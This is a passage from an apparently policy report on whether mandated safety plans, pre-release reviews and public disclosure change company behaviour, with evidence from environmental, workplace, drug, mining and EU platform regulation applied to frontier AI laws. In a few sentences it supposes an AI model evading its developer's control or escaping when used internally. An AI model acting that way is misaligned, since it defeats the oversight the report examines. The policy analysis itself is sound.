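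However, states chose whether to adopt these laws, and a state that passes a planning law may also start inspecting more often or prosecuting more polluters. Comparing changes over time accounts for lasting differences between states, but not for stricter enforcement that began in the same year as the law. The total in pounds also counts a mild irritant the same as a potent carcinogen, so the danger may have fallen much less than the weight.

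A harder problem is that factories estimate their own releases. A plant that has to study its chemicals may find leaks it had missed, so its reported total could rise while its real pollution fell. Managers who expect scrutiny may also pick the lower of two defensible estimates. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a working paper on the same kind of state programme, argues that better monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports.

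Another loophole is that plants have to report a chemical only if they use more than a set amount. A plant whose use drops just below that threshold can stop reporting the chemical, so its releases seem to vanish. Bennear examined whether plants reported fewer chemicals as well as fewer pounds. The rise in source reduction makes it less likely that the whole effect came from changes in how plants reported their releases, though source reduction was also self-reported.

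Other studies that Coglianese and Nash describe had weaker results. In 1998 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started a voluntary programme in which metal-finishing firms agreed to better management practices and ambitious targets. About 300 joined and showed large improvements since 1992, but many of those came before the programme began.

In a survey of 3,200 factories, those whose customers had required a formal environmental management system reported improvements in energy use, recycling and spills, but not in other areas. Many of the researchers and officials at the conference on which Coglianese and Nash's article is based thought that the largest improvements needed heavy investment or a different business strategy. They doubted that a planning requirement alone would persuade a firm to make such changes.

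### California's written safety programmes

Since July 1991, California has required every employer to have a written programme for preventing injuries. The programme must name the people responsible and include ways to find hazards, correct them, investigate accidents and train workers. An inspector can cite an employer for having no written programme or for failing at a specific part of one.

Mendeloff, Gray and colleagues (2011), in *An Evaluation of the California Injury and Illness Prevention Program*, compared how injury rates changed after each kind of citation. Their study for the research organisation RAND used employers' own injury logs, mostly from workplaces with at least 40 employees. It covered 475 workplaces that inspectors had visited for ordinary reasons and 441 they had visited after an accident. The researchers gave more weight to the ordinary inspections because employers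 often improve safety after a serious accident whether or not an inspector comes.

| What the inspector cited | Change in injury rate after an ordinary inspection | Change after an accident inspection |
|---|---|---|
| No written programme | +16% (p = 0.26) | +9% (p = 0.55) |
| Any specific failure | −20% (p = 0.07) | −10% (p = 0.31) |
| Failure to train workers | −36% (p = 0.08) | −24% (p = 0.07) |
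| Failure to investigate accidents | −24% (p = 0.38) | −7% (p = 0.83) |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the citations had no effect. Mendeloff and colleagues give the fall after citations for specific failures as 22 per cent in some passages and 26 per cent in others. Their model uses logarithms, so the coefficient of −0.22 converts to a fall of 1 − e^(−0.22), which is 20 per cent. The table converts the other coefficients in the same way. According to RAND's summary of the final report, the fall was more than 20 per cent, and inspectors cited specific failures in only about 5 per cent of inspections.

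The first two rows are among the most useful results from any industry on whether documents change conduct. Employers in the first row had to write a document, and most apparently did, because later inspections found far fewer repeat violations. Yet their injuries did not fall. The 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated from the p-value, runs from roughly a 10 per cent fall to a 50 per cent rise, which makes a large benefit unlikely. Employers in the second row had to change something they did, such as training their workers, and their injuries probably fell.

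Inspectors' habits help explain this. Senior officials at the state's safety agency told the researchers that many inspectors only asked whether the employer had a written programme. An employer could satisfy them by producing one, and the median fine for not having one was $140.

None of the results for ordinary inspections is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Mendeloff and colleagues also ran the test on injury reports that insurers send to the state, and found no effect from any kind of citation. Those data were worse, since officials thought about a quarter of the required reports were missing, but a strong effect should probably have appeared in both datasets.

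The employers also differed from the start. More than half of those without a written programme had fewer than 20 workers. They had lower recorded injury rates before the inspection than other employers, possibly because small firms report fewer of their injuries, so their recorded rates had less room to fall. Employers that had failed to train workers or investigate accidents began with worse records, and an unusually bad year tends to be followed by a better one even if nobody intervenes. Training failures also brought the highest fines. The analysis accounted for whether an employer was fined but not for how much, so some of the improvement may have come from the size of the fine.

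*Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program* (2026) found a similar contrast between enrolling in a safety programme and doing the work in the plan. Enrolling had a weak and inconsistent link with injury rates, but firms that completed their action plans had up to 14 per cent fewer injuries that kept people off work, excluding COVID-19 cases. The plans may not have caused this difference. Better-run firms may have been more likely to finish, and some firms may have learned to handle claims in ways that kept injuries out of that category.

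Across California, the requirement made no visible difference to deaths at work. The state's fatality rate rose relative to the national rate in the first years after the rule began. In construction, which had the most deaths, California's improvement was in the middle of the range for large states. Mendeloff and colleagues estimated that citations for specific failures prevented between 36 and 120 injuries a year at inspected workplaces in the industries they studied. That reduction is far too small to show up in statewide figures.

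They suggested that inspectors keep looking for physical hazards and, on finding one, ask the manager why the safety programme hadn't prevented it. British inspectors already did much the same with employers' risk assessments. After an incident, an AI regulator could similarly ask which step in the developer's framework should have caught the problem, who was responsible for that step, and what they did.

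### From common injuries to rare disasters

Chemical accidents are a closer comparison than pollution or workplace injuries, which happen all the time, because the AI laws in California and New York are mainly about catastrophes. After an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people in 1984, American regulators turned to mandatory planning. Since the 1990s, firms holding large amounts of dangerous chemicals have had to work out what could go wrong in each process, write operating procedures, train staff in them and plan for emergencies. Workplace safety rules also require a compliance audit every three years.

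The extensive statistics on these plants don't show whether the risk plans work. Coglianese and Nash describe an analysis by Paul Kleindorfer of nearly 2,000 accidents at more than 15,000 chemical facilities. Accident and injury rates varied with economic conditions, regulation and the surrounding community. But the planning rules applied nationwide, so researchers couldn't compare states with and without them, as they could for pollution plans. Even a proven fall in ordinary accidents would be weak evidence that the plans help prevent another Bhopal, because disasters of that size are too rare to affect the count.

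The effect of HACCP plans is hard to isolate for a different reason. The US Department of Agriculture introduced the plans for meat and poultry together with limits on salmonella and E. coli, which it enforced through sampling. If contamination fell afterwards, the limits might have contributed as much as the plans.

Reducing small accidents may not reduce the risk of large ones. *Considerations for Choosing a Regulatory Design*, a chapter of the US National Academies' 2018 report *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, makes this point about offshore oil. An operator can reduce injuries from drilling, maintenance and helicopter flights while doing little about the combinations of faults that make a platform explode or capsize. By the same reasoning, an AI company could greatly reduce harmful chatbot answers while barely changing the chance that a model evades the company's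 control. The full report concludes that there is a lack of systematic research on which kinds of regulation work for which problems.

So the size of these effects probably does not transfer to AI. Neither Bennear's result nor the 20 per cent fall in injuries is a reason to expect any particular fall in catastrophic risk. There are also far fewer AI developers than factories. Ten developers with the same accident rate as Kleindorfer's chemical plants would have about one accident to study.

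The distinction between having a programme and carrying it out is more likely to transfer to AI, since it depends more on how organisations respond to inspection than on what they make. Although a regulator can't count the catastrophes a developer has prevented, it can check whether staff ran the tests in the framework, whether they ran them on the version of the model that was released, and whether anyone fixed the problems they found. These checks resemble the ones behind the Californian citations for poor training. Checking that a framework is on the company's website is closer to checking that a factory has a written programme.

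A required plan could change how AI developers work sooner than it does in older industries. Coglianese and Nash report the view that a plan's largest effects may not appear until a company designs its next product, because the information takes time to reach the designers. A chemical firm might not design a new product for years, while AI developers often start on a new model within months.

Regulators of other dangerous industries rarely rely on plans alone. American pipeline rules, the National Academies explain, require a standard electrical method of preventing corrosion, because engineers understand corrosion well and the same method works almost everywhere. The rules set a formula for the highest safe pressure and let the designer choose the steel. They require a tailored plan for damage by diggers and farm machinery, because that risk depends on what surrounds each stretch of pipe.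 An AI law could likewise set fixed requirements, such as basic security for model weights, for problems that already have a dependable remedy, and require plans for dangers that nobody yet knows how to address in a standard way.

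## Whether a missing document can stop a launch

Under the planning laws described so far, a firm can usually keep operating while officials decide whether its plan is adequate, but under a release gate the product has to wait. The weakest gates require only that a document exist. Stronger ones require the document to be adequate and allow a court to halt the project if it isn't. The strongest keep the product off the market until a regulator has accepted it.

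### TikTok Lite: a launch without an assessment

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) places its heaviest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year these services must assess how they could contribute to "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content or damage to users' mental health. Before launching any new function likely to have a critical impact, they must also assess its risks and send the European Commission a report, which the Commission does not have to approve.

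In April 2024 TikTok released an app called TikTok Lite in France and Spain. Users earned points for watching videos, liking them and inviting friends, and could exchange the points for rewards such as Amazon vouchers. On 17 April the European Commission gave TikTok 24 hours to produce its risk assessment, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission opens proceedings against TikTok*. TikTok missed the deadline, and a senior official quoted in Agence Europe's *TikTok lambasted for second time by EU* complained that the company had not sent a single document.

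On 22 April the Commission opened formal proceedings and announced that it intended to suspend the rewards programme throughout the EU while it assessed the programme's safety. TikTok had two days to object, according to CDE Almería's *European Commission initiates second formal procedure against TikTok*. TikTok itself suspended the programme on 24 April, and on 5 August it gave legally binding commitments to withdraw it from the EU permanently and not to launch a substitute. The case took 105 days and was the first the Commission closed under the DSA, as the European Commission's *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU* (2024) records.

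Here a missing document helped remove a product from the market. The Commission could establish within days that it had received no report, whereas proving that the rewards made teenagers use the app compulsively might have taken years. But the launch went ahead without the report, and people in two countries used the programme until the Commission intervened.

The missing report was probably only one of TikTok's reasons for withdrawing the rewards scheme. If it had been the only one, TikTok could have written the report and relaunched. The Commission also objected to the rewards themselves, which it thought might be addictive, especially for children. TikTok may have decided that a new scheme in two countries was not worth a long dispute. Because the case ended in commitments, the Commission never made a final finding that TikTok had skipped the assessment.

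### Grok: a dispute over what the duty covers

The same duty has had much less visible effect on Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. X has offered Grok's functions in various forms since 2024, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026). In late 2025 and early 2026, people used it to undress real people in photographs, including children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

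On 26 January 2026 the European Commission began investigating X, partly to determine whether it had assessed the risks of Grok's functions and submitted a report before deploying them (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission's enforcement log, updated on 6 November, lists no findings in the case. Vergnolle still treated it as unresolved on 3 December, 311 days after it began.

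X had already restricted the image editing in January, before the investigation opened. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) describes an international outcry over the images. That outcry is more likely to have prompted the restriction than the missing report.

Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok. She argues that X should have covered it because Grok is legally either part of X or a "related system". One of the reports also classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The dispute over Grok's status shows a weakness in requiring assessments before launch, because a company has to recognise that a new function is risky before it knows that an assessment is required. TikTok Lite was a separate app with a launch date, but it may be unclear when the duty begins for an AI system that is added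 to an existing service and updated repeatedly.

The question will soon matter directly to OpenAI, because the DSA's risk duties will apply to ChatGPT from January 2027. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function. They think there is a case for treating the rest of the chatbot as a related system that OpenAI must also assess, but the Commission has not settled this yet.

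### What the platforms wrote

Platforms have published many risk assessments since the DSA took effect, and reviewers have mostly found them weak. EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* presents a review by ECNL, a European civil liberties organisation, which found some progress, but reports of more than 100 pages still relied on general declarations and often gave no evidence that safeguards worked. The Knight-Georgetown Institute gives the example of YouTube, which considered in its assessment whether children might become addicted and listed tools for limiting screen time, but did not say whether those tools reduced the risk.

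Part of the problem is that nobody told the platforms how to assess risks. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) looked at reports from eight platforms and found that each used its own approach, except that Facebook and Instagram, which have the same owner, shared one. The European Board for Digital Services, a group of national regulators, has published a report on systemic risks, but *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) points out that it covers only risks that have already materialised. The Board's report is therefore not much help to a company trying to foresee what a new feature will do.

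Several of these reviewers campaign for stricter regulation, but the Commission has reached similar conclusions using its own evidence. In May 2026 it fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million for a poor risk assessment that relied on general information about online retail instead of evidence about Temu's own site. In a mystery shopping exercise the Commission had paid for, a very high percentage of the chargers bought on Temu failed basic safety tests, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026).

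The fine shows that a company can't always satisfy the DSA with whatever document it chooses to produce. But the fine came 19 months after proceedings began, and Temu kept trading throughout. The remedy is largely more analysis. The plan that the Commission accepted in October includes a risk analysis specific to Temu and reliable measures of whether its safeguards work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026).

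A company may also identify a risk in its reports and still do little about it. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from fraudulent advertisements. Meta had identified the risk, but it stayed largely unchanged over the company's first four annual reports, according to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission also thought that Meta had not properly assessed how likely or severe the risk was. Meta can still contest these findings.

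### Environmental statements that a court can reject

American environmental law has a longer record of stopping projects over inadequate documents. Since 1970 the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) has required federal agencies to write an environmental impact statement before they build, fund or permit a project likely to affect the environment significantly. The statement describes the likely damage and compares the project with alternatives. Opponents can sue if they think the analysis is poor, and a court can cancel the approval until the agency corrects the analysis.

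The court can't make the agency choose the less harmful option. The Supreme Court settled this in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), a dispute over a ski resort in a national forest in Washington State. A lower court had ruled that the Forest Service needed a complete plan for limiting the damage, including the damage to a herd of mule deer. The Supreme Court disagreed. It held that NEPA prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action", and that the Forest Service could have approved the resort even if it expected to lose the entire herd, provided it had examined the loss properly. (The resort was never built, after years of further disputes.)

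In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court also made it harder to challenge the quality of an agency's analysis. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry oil out of a remote part of Utah, after writing a statement of about 3,600 pages. An appeals court cancelled the approval because the board had not looked closely enough at the extra drilling and refining the railway would bring. The Supreme Court reversed that decision and told judges to defer substantially to agencies on how much detail to include. It held that agencies need not study the effects of separate projects. It also said that a flawed statement does not automatically justify cancelling a project, particularly if a better one would probably have led to the same decision.

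It is hard to measure whether the statements improved projects, because NEPA applied to every federal agency from the same date. In the best-known attempt to explain their effect, *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), Serge Taylor studied the Forest Service and the Army Corps of Engineers. He argued that much of the change came through the people agencies hired to write the statements. Biologists and other specialists joined organisations dominated by foresters and engineers, and could suggest less damaging designs while plans could still change. Their colleagues had reason to listen because outsiders could sue over a bad statement, and those outsiders depended on information the specialists had put in writing.

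Taylor's account depends on both the specialists and the outsiders. The threat of a lawsuit made the specialists harder to ignore, and their analysis gave the outsiders more to use in court. The account describes how two agencies worked, so it can't show what share of projects changed or how much damage was avoided.

An environmental impact statement can lead to a useful precaution. In the late 1990s the Department of Energy was preparing a statement for Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. Reviewers of the draft raised the danger of wildfire, so the department analysed it and the laboratory cleared trees around vulnerable buildings. In May 2000 a large fire burned thousands of acres of the site, and the department credited the clearance with helping to protect the buildings. Supporters of NEPA choose successes like this one as examples, so we can't tell from it how often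 such successes happen.

Agencies also change projects to avoid writing a full statement. *Toward a Smarter NEPA* (Karkkainen, 2002) describes how an agency can add enough safeguards to bring a project's expected damage below the level that requires a full statement, then write a much shorter assessment. These safeguards may be one of the law's more valuable effects, though few of these agencies check afterwards that they worked. AI laws that apply only above a set amount of computing power create a less useful incentive, because a developer can stay under the limit without making its model safer.

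In *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010–2018)*, the White House Council on Environmental Quality (2020) examined 1,276 statements and found that agencies took a median of 3.5 years from announcing the statement to making the decision. A quarter of the statements took more than six years. Some of that time went on design, funding and other permits, so abolishing the statements would not have saved all of it. In 2023 Congress set a two-year deadline and, for most statements, a limit of 150 pages.

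Lawsuits can add years more. *Understanding NEPA Litigation* (Chiappa et al., 2024) covers 387 cases that reached the federal appeals courts between 2013 and 2022. Agencies won about 80 per cent, and an average of 4.2 years passed between the environmental approval and the end of the case. The study's publisher, the Breakthrough Institute, campaigns for faster permitting. Work also did not always stop while a case continued. Still, letting any opponent challenge an approval in court will delay many projects whose documents turn out to be acceptable.

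### Drugs that a regulator must approve

Before a company can sell a new drug in the United States, it has to convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and effective. It submits trial results, usually including data on individual patients, and the agency's own statisticians and doctors reanalyse them. If they are not satisfied, the agency sends a letter explaining what is wrong and the company can't sell the drug.

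The FDA often refuses to approve a new drug the first time a company applies. *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval of Initial Applications for New Drugs, 2000–2012* (Sacks et al., 2014) examined 302 applications for drugs with new active ingredients. The FDA approved half of them (151) the first time. It approved another 71 after the companies applied again, with a median delay of 435 days, and had not approved the remaining 80 by the end of the study.

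The refused applications often had problems that a company could fix only by doing more research. Some companies had not established the right dose, and others had measured outcomes that mattered little to patients. About three quarters of the drugs that never won approval had shown weaknesses in effectiveness, compared with 39 per cent of those approved later. Safety concerns were about equally common in both groups. In *Comparison of Content of FDA Letters Not Approving Applications for New Drugs and Associated Public Announcements from Sponsors*, Lurie and colleagues (2015) found that 32 of 61 refusal letters asked for a new clinical trial.

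In 2008, for example, the FDA refused to approve sugammadex, a drug that reverses the effect of muscle relaxants after surgery, because of concerns about allergic reactions. It refused again in 2013, after finding problems with how some sites had run a study meant to answer those concerns. Merck, which had become the manufacturer by then, ran another study, in which one of the 299 healthy volunteers who received the drug had a severe allergic reaction. The FDA approved sugammadex in December 2015 with a warning on the label. The refusals led the company to collect evidence it would not otherwise have collected, and American doctors learned more about the risk, but American patients got the drug about seven years after it became available in Europe in 2008.

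Refusals understate the effect of requiring approval before sale, because companies drop many weak drugs before applying. Drugs that reached the market under an easier rule give a better indication. Between 1938 and 1962 an American company had to show that a drug was safe but not that it worked. The FDA later reviewed the effectiveness of those drugs, which had been on sale for years. By 1984 it had dealt with 3,443 of them and judged 1,051, or 31 per cent, ineffective.

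A case from the same period shows that a drug can reach patients even while a regulator blocks its sale. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide in the United States as a sedative. The law then let a drug go on sale after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, kept thalidomide off the market by repeatedly returning the application as incomplete and asking for better evidence. The company gave up in 1962, after doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of children. But the company had already given tablets to more than 1,000 American doctors, supposedly for testing, and some American children were born with the same defects.

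### Whether any AI law can hold back a model

As of December 2026, no AI law in force in the EU or the American states requires a regulator to accept a general-purpose model's safety documents before release. The European Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, but it has to act on its own initiative. The AI Act's requirements for outside certification of some high-risk systems do not apply yet. Other laws can require approval before an AI product is sold. Software that diagnoses disease, for instance, often needs clearance under medical device rules.

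The EU's new ban on "nudification" systems comes closer to a condition of sale. Since 2 December 2026, a provider may not put an AI system on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards against making sexual images of people without their consent (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). The ban requires working safeguards, not just an analysis of them, but no official has to inspect them before launch. The Brussels Times reports that 81 members of the European Parliament were worried that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban.

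China does have an acceptance gate. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies offering generative AI services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. In practice, officials test a service before the public can use it. A technical standard issued in 2024 told developers to prepare at least 500 questions that a model should refuse to answer, and to show that it refused at least 95 per cent of them. Much of this testing concerns political content, so it is weak evidence of whether a regulator could judge the danger of a biological or cyber attack. But it does show that a government can make AI developers wait to release a service, and that they will build in the behaviour it tests for.

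New York nearly adopted a different sort of limit. The original RAISE bill, which the legislature passed in June 2025, prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least a billion dollars of damage, in certain kinds of disaster. Developers would have judged the risk themselves, without needing anyone's approval. The state's attorney general could have sued them for a court order and penalties of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations.

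Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it to follow California's law more closely, according to Davis Polk. She signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027. Like California's law, it holds large developers to the rules they set in their own frameworks for when to release a model, but it does not bar unreasonably risky releases.

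The remaining precondition for launch in the New York law is the disclosure statement about a company's ownership and contacts. A developer that fails to keep one on file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million. The law also rules out private lawsuits, so nobody outside government can use it to challenge a poor risk analysis in court. It therefore lacks the outside pressure that Taylor thought gave environmental specialists their influence.

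### What a delay costs and what it can prevent

Delaying a safe product harms everyone who would have benefited from it. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, Philipson and colleagues (2008) studied a 1992 law under which drug companies pay fees so that the FDA can hire more reviewers. They estimated that the faster approvals gained patients well over 100,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons took away at most about 56,000, even on pessimistic assumptions. The agency shortened the wait by hiring more reviewers, and still required approval before release.

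Faster reviews can also carry risks. The 1992 law set review deadlines, and Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons than those approved at other times. Reviewers under time pressure may have missed problems, but drugs with difficult evidence may also be more likely to take until the deadline.

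Suppose a required review delays an AI model's release by D days, and society loses benefits worth c for each day of delay. Let p be the chance that the model has a flaw that would cause harm H, and q the chance that the review would find the flaw and lead to a fix. Roughly, the delay is worthwhile if pqH > Dc.

Suppose a 60-day review costs $20 million a day, or $1.2 billion in all. If a flaw would cause $50 billion of harm and the review would catch half of such flaws (q = 0.5), the expected benefit is p × $25 billion, where p is the share of models with such a flaw. The review is then worthwhile only if p is above 4.8 per cent. For an equally effective 10-day review, the threshold is 0.8 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show why a short review limited to the most capable models is easier to justify than a long one for every update. The result also depends heavily on q, because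 a review that catches nothing adds the cost of delay without any benefit.

Drug reviewers use randomised trials, an accepted test of whether a drug works, and have decades of experience reading the results. Nobody has an equally trusted test for whether an AI model could help cause a catastrophe. Without one, an official who had to approve a model might let everything through, or might refuse useful models because officials tend to get more blame for a disaster than for a delay. A wait of 435 days, the median for the drugs approved on a later attempt, would also outlast the commercial life of many AI models.

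Delaying a release achieves less if users can get an equally dangerous model elsewhere. Blocking public release also wouldn't stop the developer from using the model inside the company, where it could still escape control or be stolen. Thalidomide's manufacturer got the drug to thousands of patients and called it testing, and an AI developer could similarly give a model to selected customers as a "preview" while its application was pending. California's definition of deployment leaves some room for this, because it excludes giving a model to a third party mainly to develop or evaluate it.

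## Whether publication puts pressure on companies

California does not require a regulator to approve a frontier model's safety documents before launch, so the state relies partly on other people reading them. For publication to change what a developer does, the information has to reach someone who understands it, cares about it and can make the company lose something, such as a sale, an employee or its reputation. The company then has to expect that loss and decide that it would lose less by changing its conduct. Tomar (2023), in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, calls this process an action cycle.

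A system card has several possible readers. A bank choosing a chatbot for its staff can ask questions before signing a contract, or buy from a competitor. Ordinary users can switch too, but few will read a long technical document. Investors can sell their shares or press managers for an explanation. Journalists can alert people with more power over the company to a weak test. Outside researchers can repeat a test and publish a different result, if the card contains enough detail. Employees can object, resign or talk to a reporter, and they may know what the card leaves out. Rival developers can copy a good safeguard or criticise a missing one.

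Not all investors and customers want a safer model. An investor may prefer an early launch, and a customer may dislike a model that refuses too many requests. If a model mainly endangers other people, customers have little selfish reason to leave.

### Safety citations in mine owners' accounts

Some of the best evidence that publication can change conduct comes from American mines. In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded with a section of the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about finance. The section required mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial markets regulator, to include their serious safety citations in their financial reports and to file a notice within four business days if an inspector found an imminent danger. The mine safety regulator had posted the same citations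 on its website since 2000, so the law only changed where people would see them.

*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared 2,726 mines whose owners had to include safety records in their financial reports with 23,533 whose owners did not. Citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11 per cent at the covered mines relative to the others, and injuries fell by about 13 per cent. At coal mines, where the researchers could measure output reliably, workers produced less per hour, which raised labour costs by about 0.9 per cent of revenue. The fall in productivity makes the safety improvement more believable, because changing only the paperwork should not have reduced output.

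There is some evidence against two other explanations. One is that anger about the disaster put more pressure on large, well-known companies than on small private ones. But the two groups of mines had followed similar trends before the law, and they had responded alike in 2006, when fatal accidents led Congress to tighten the rules for every mine. The other is that inspectors became reluctant to write citations that would end up in a company's accounts. If they had been downgrading serious violations, minor citations should have increased at the covered mines, and Christensen and colleagues found no sign of that. The fall in injuries also suggests a real change, although mines report their own injuries.

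Investors were probably part of the reason. When an owner filed notice of an imminent danger, its share price fell by 0.41 per cent on average (median 0.20). Mutual funds reduced their holdings in quarters with such a notice, especially funds that promised socially responsible investment. A fall of 0.41 per cent would reduce the value of a $10 billion company by $41 million, far more than the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53.

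Investors could have found the citations earlier, but it would have taken work, because the regulator's database often listed a mine under the name of a subsidiary and the average covered company owned about 24 mines. The financial reports gave the total for each company. Senior managers also had to certify those reports every quarter, which may have drawn their attention to the safety record.

### Factories that read about each other

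Greenhouse gas reporting seems to have worked through different readers. In 2010 more than 6,200 American facilities had to start measuring their emissions and reporting them to the Environmental Protection Agency, which first published the figures in January 2012. Tomar compared these facilities with Canadian ones, which had been disclosing their emissions since 2004. After publication, the American facilities' emissions fell by 7.9 per cent relative to those of the Canadian facilities.

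Measuring emissions and reporting them privately had no significant effect before that, although this result is less secure because Tomar had to estimate what the facilities emitted before anyone measured it. The result gives some reason to doubt the effect of documents that only a regulator sees, such as the reports that signatories of the EU's code send to the AI Office. However, the AI Office can restrict a dangerous model, whereas the emissions programme mainly collected data.

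Tomar found no strong evidence of pressure from investors, customers or the general public. Instead, managers seem to have used the figures to compare their plants with their rivals'. Facilities that emitted a lot for their output, compared with rivals' published data, tended to make larger cuts afterwards. So did companies that often looked up their rivals' financial reports. The prospect of new laws seems to have mattered as well, since emissions fell further in states whose senators supported action on climate change.

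AI developers might respond to one another in the same way. They also face the prospect of stricter laws, and a safety team that sees a rival run a better test can use it to argue for a larger budget. But copying a more thorough safety test usually only adds to an AI company's costs, whereas a factory that copies an efficient rival may save money on fuel.

Some of the fall in reported emissions may also not reflect a fall in total emissions. In *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, Yang, Muller and Liang found that power plants covered by the programme reduced their emission rates by 7 per cent. They found no reduction across whole companies, because firms that also owned plants exempt from reporting shifted emissions to them. At some small exempt plants, emissions rose by at least 25 per cent, according to NBER's *Emissions Disclosure Requirements Lower CO₂ Output*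 (2021). Bauckloh, Klein and colleagues likewise found that affected firms lowered their carbon intensity (emissions relative to the amount of business they do) but not their total emissions.

The studies disagree about investors too. Yang and colleagues found larger reductions at plants with publicly traded owners, which suggests that shareholders did matter in the power industry. The shifting of emissions may be the more worrying result for AI. A developer could similarly keep its riskiest model in-house, where SB 53's public reports would not cover it.

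### Surgeons who turned away sick patients

Publishing results can do harm if the people being measured can choose which cases to take. In December 1990 New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for heart bypass patients, and it later added figures for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania published similar report cards from November 1992. Both states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, but surgeons can often see dangers that aren't recorded in the data, so they could improve their scores by refusing the riskiest patients. In one survey, 63 per cent of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

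Earlier studies had found that fewer bypass patients died after New York introduced its report cards. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, got much the same result when they looked only at people who had the operation. They then looked at elderly heart attack patients, whether or not they had surgery, and compared New York and Pennsylvania with other states between 1987 and 1994.

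In that larger group, bypass operations increased, but only among healthier patients. Patients who had been in hospital during the year before their heart attack did worse. Their readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2 percentage points, on a base of 9.4 per cent. Hospital spending also rose. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had harmed patients overall, at least in the short run.

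The report cards also helped by making sicker heart attack patients more likely to go to teaching hospitals, which may be better at treating them. The study ended in 1994, too early to capture any slow improvement in surgical skill. But anyone relying on the published death rates would have thought the policy was a success.

An AI developer has more control over its published results than a surgeon does. It chooses the tests, decides how hard to probe for dangerous abilities, and writes the report itself. A company under pressure to look safe could ask the model easier questions or give its testers less time.

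### Three years of transparency scores

The evidence on AI is mostly about what companies disclose, and much less about what they do. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have run since 2023, scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. These cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power; the model itself, including its risks; and what happens after release. A company gets a point for each item it discloses adequately. The score measures openness, so a company that sells a dangerous model can still score high.

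*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies' average transparency score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. However, the researchers also changed how they collected information and which companies they scored.

| Edition | Companies scored | Where the information came from | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | Researchers' search of public material | 37 |
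| 2024 | 14 | Reports written by the companies | 58 |
| 2025 | 13 | Reports from 7 companies, researchers' search for the other 6 | 41 |

Companies that wrote their own reports in 2025 scored about twice as high as the rest, partly because they could reveal new facts in those reports. In addition, 55 of the 100 indicators used in 2025 were new, and only nine were unchanged. Some became stricter. A company could once earn a point for a vague description of its model's abilities, but it now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for.

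Scores fell less among the nine companies that were in both the 2024 and 2025 editions. Seven of them scored lower in 2025, but the average across all nine fell by only 5 or 6 points, about a third of the headline drop of 17. IBM rose from 64 to 95, while Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. The average for the six companies in all three editions rose by about 7 points between 2023 and 2025.

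Still, some companies became more secretive. In 2025, OpenAI no longer named the company that supplied its computing power. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data, and Meta published no technical report for its Llama 4 models. Changes to the indicators can't explain these cases, because the companies withheld the kinds of information they had previously released.

In 2025, all but one of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Wan and colleagues point out that good capability scores help sell a model, while reporting risks could expose a company to lawsuits.

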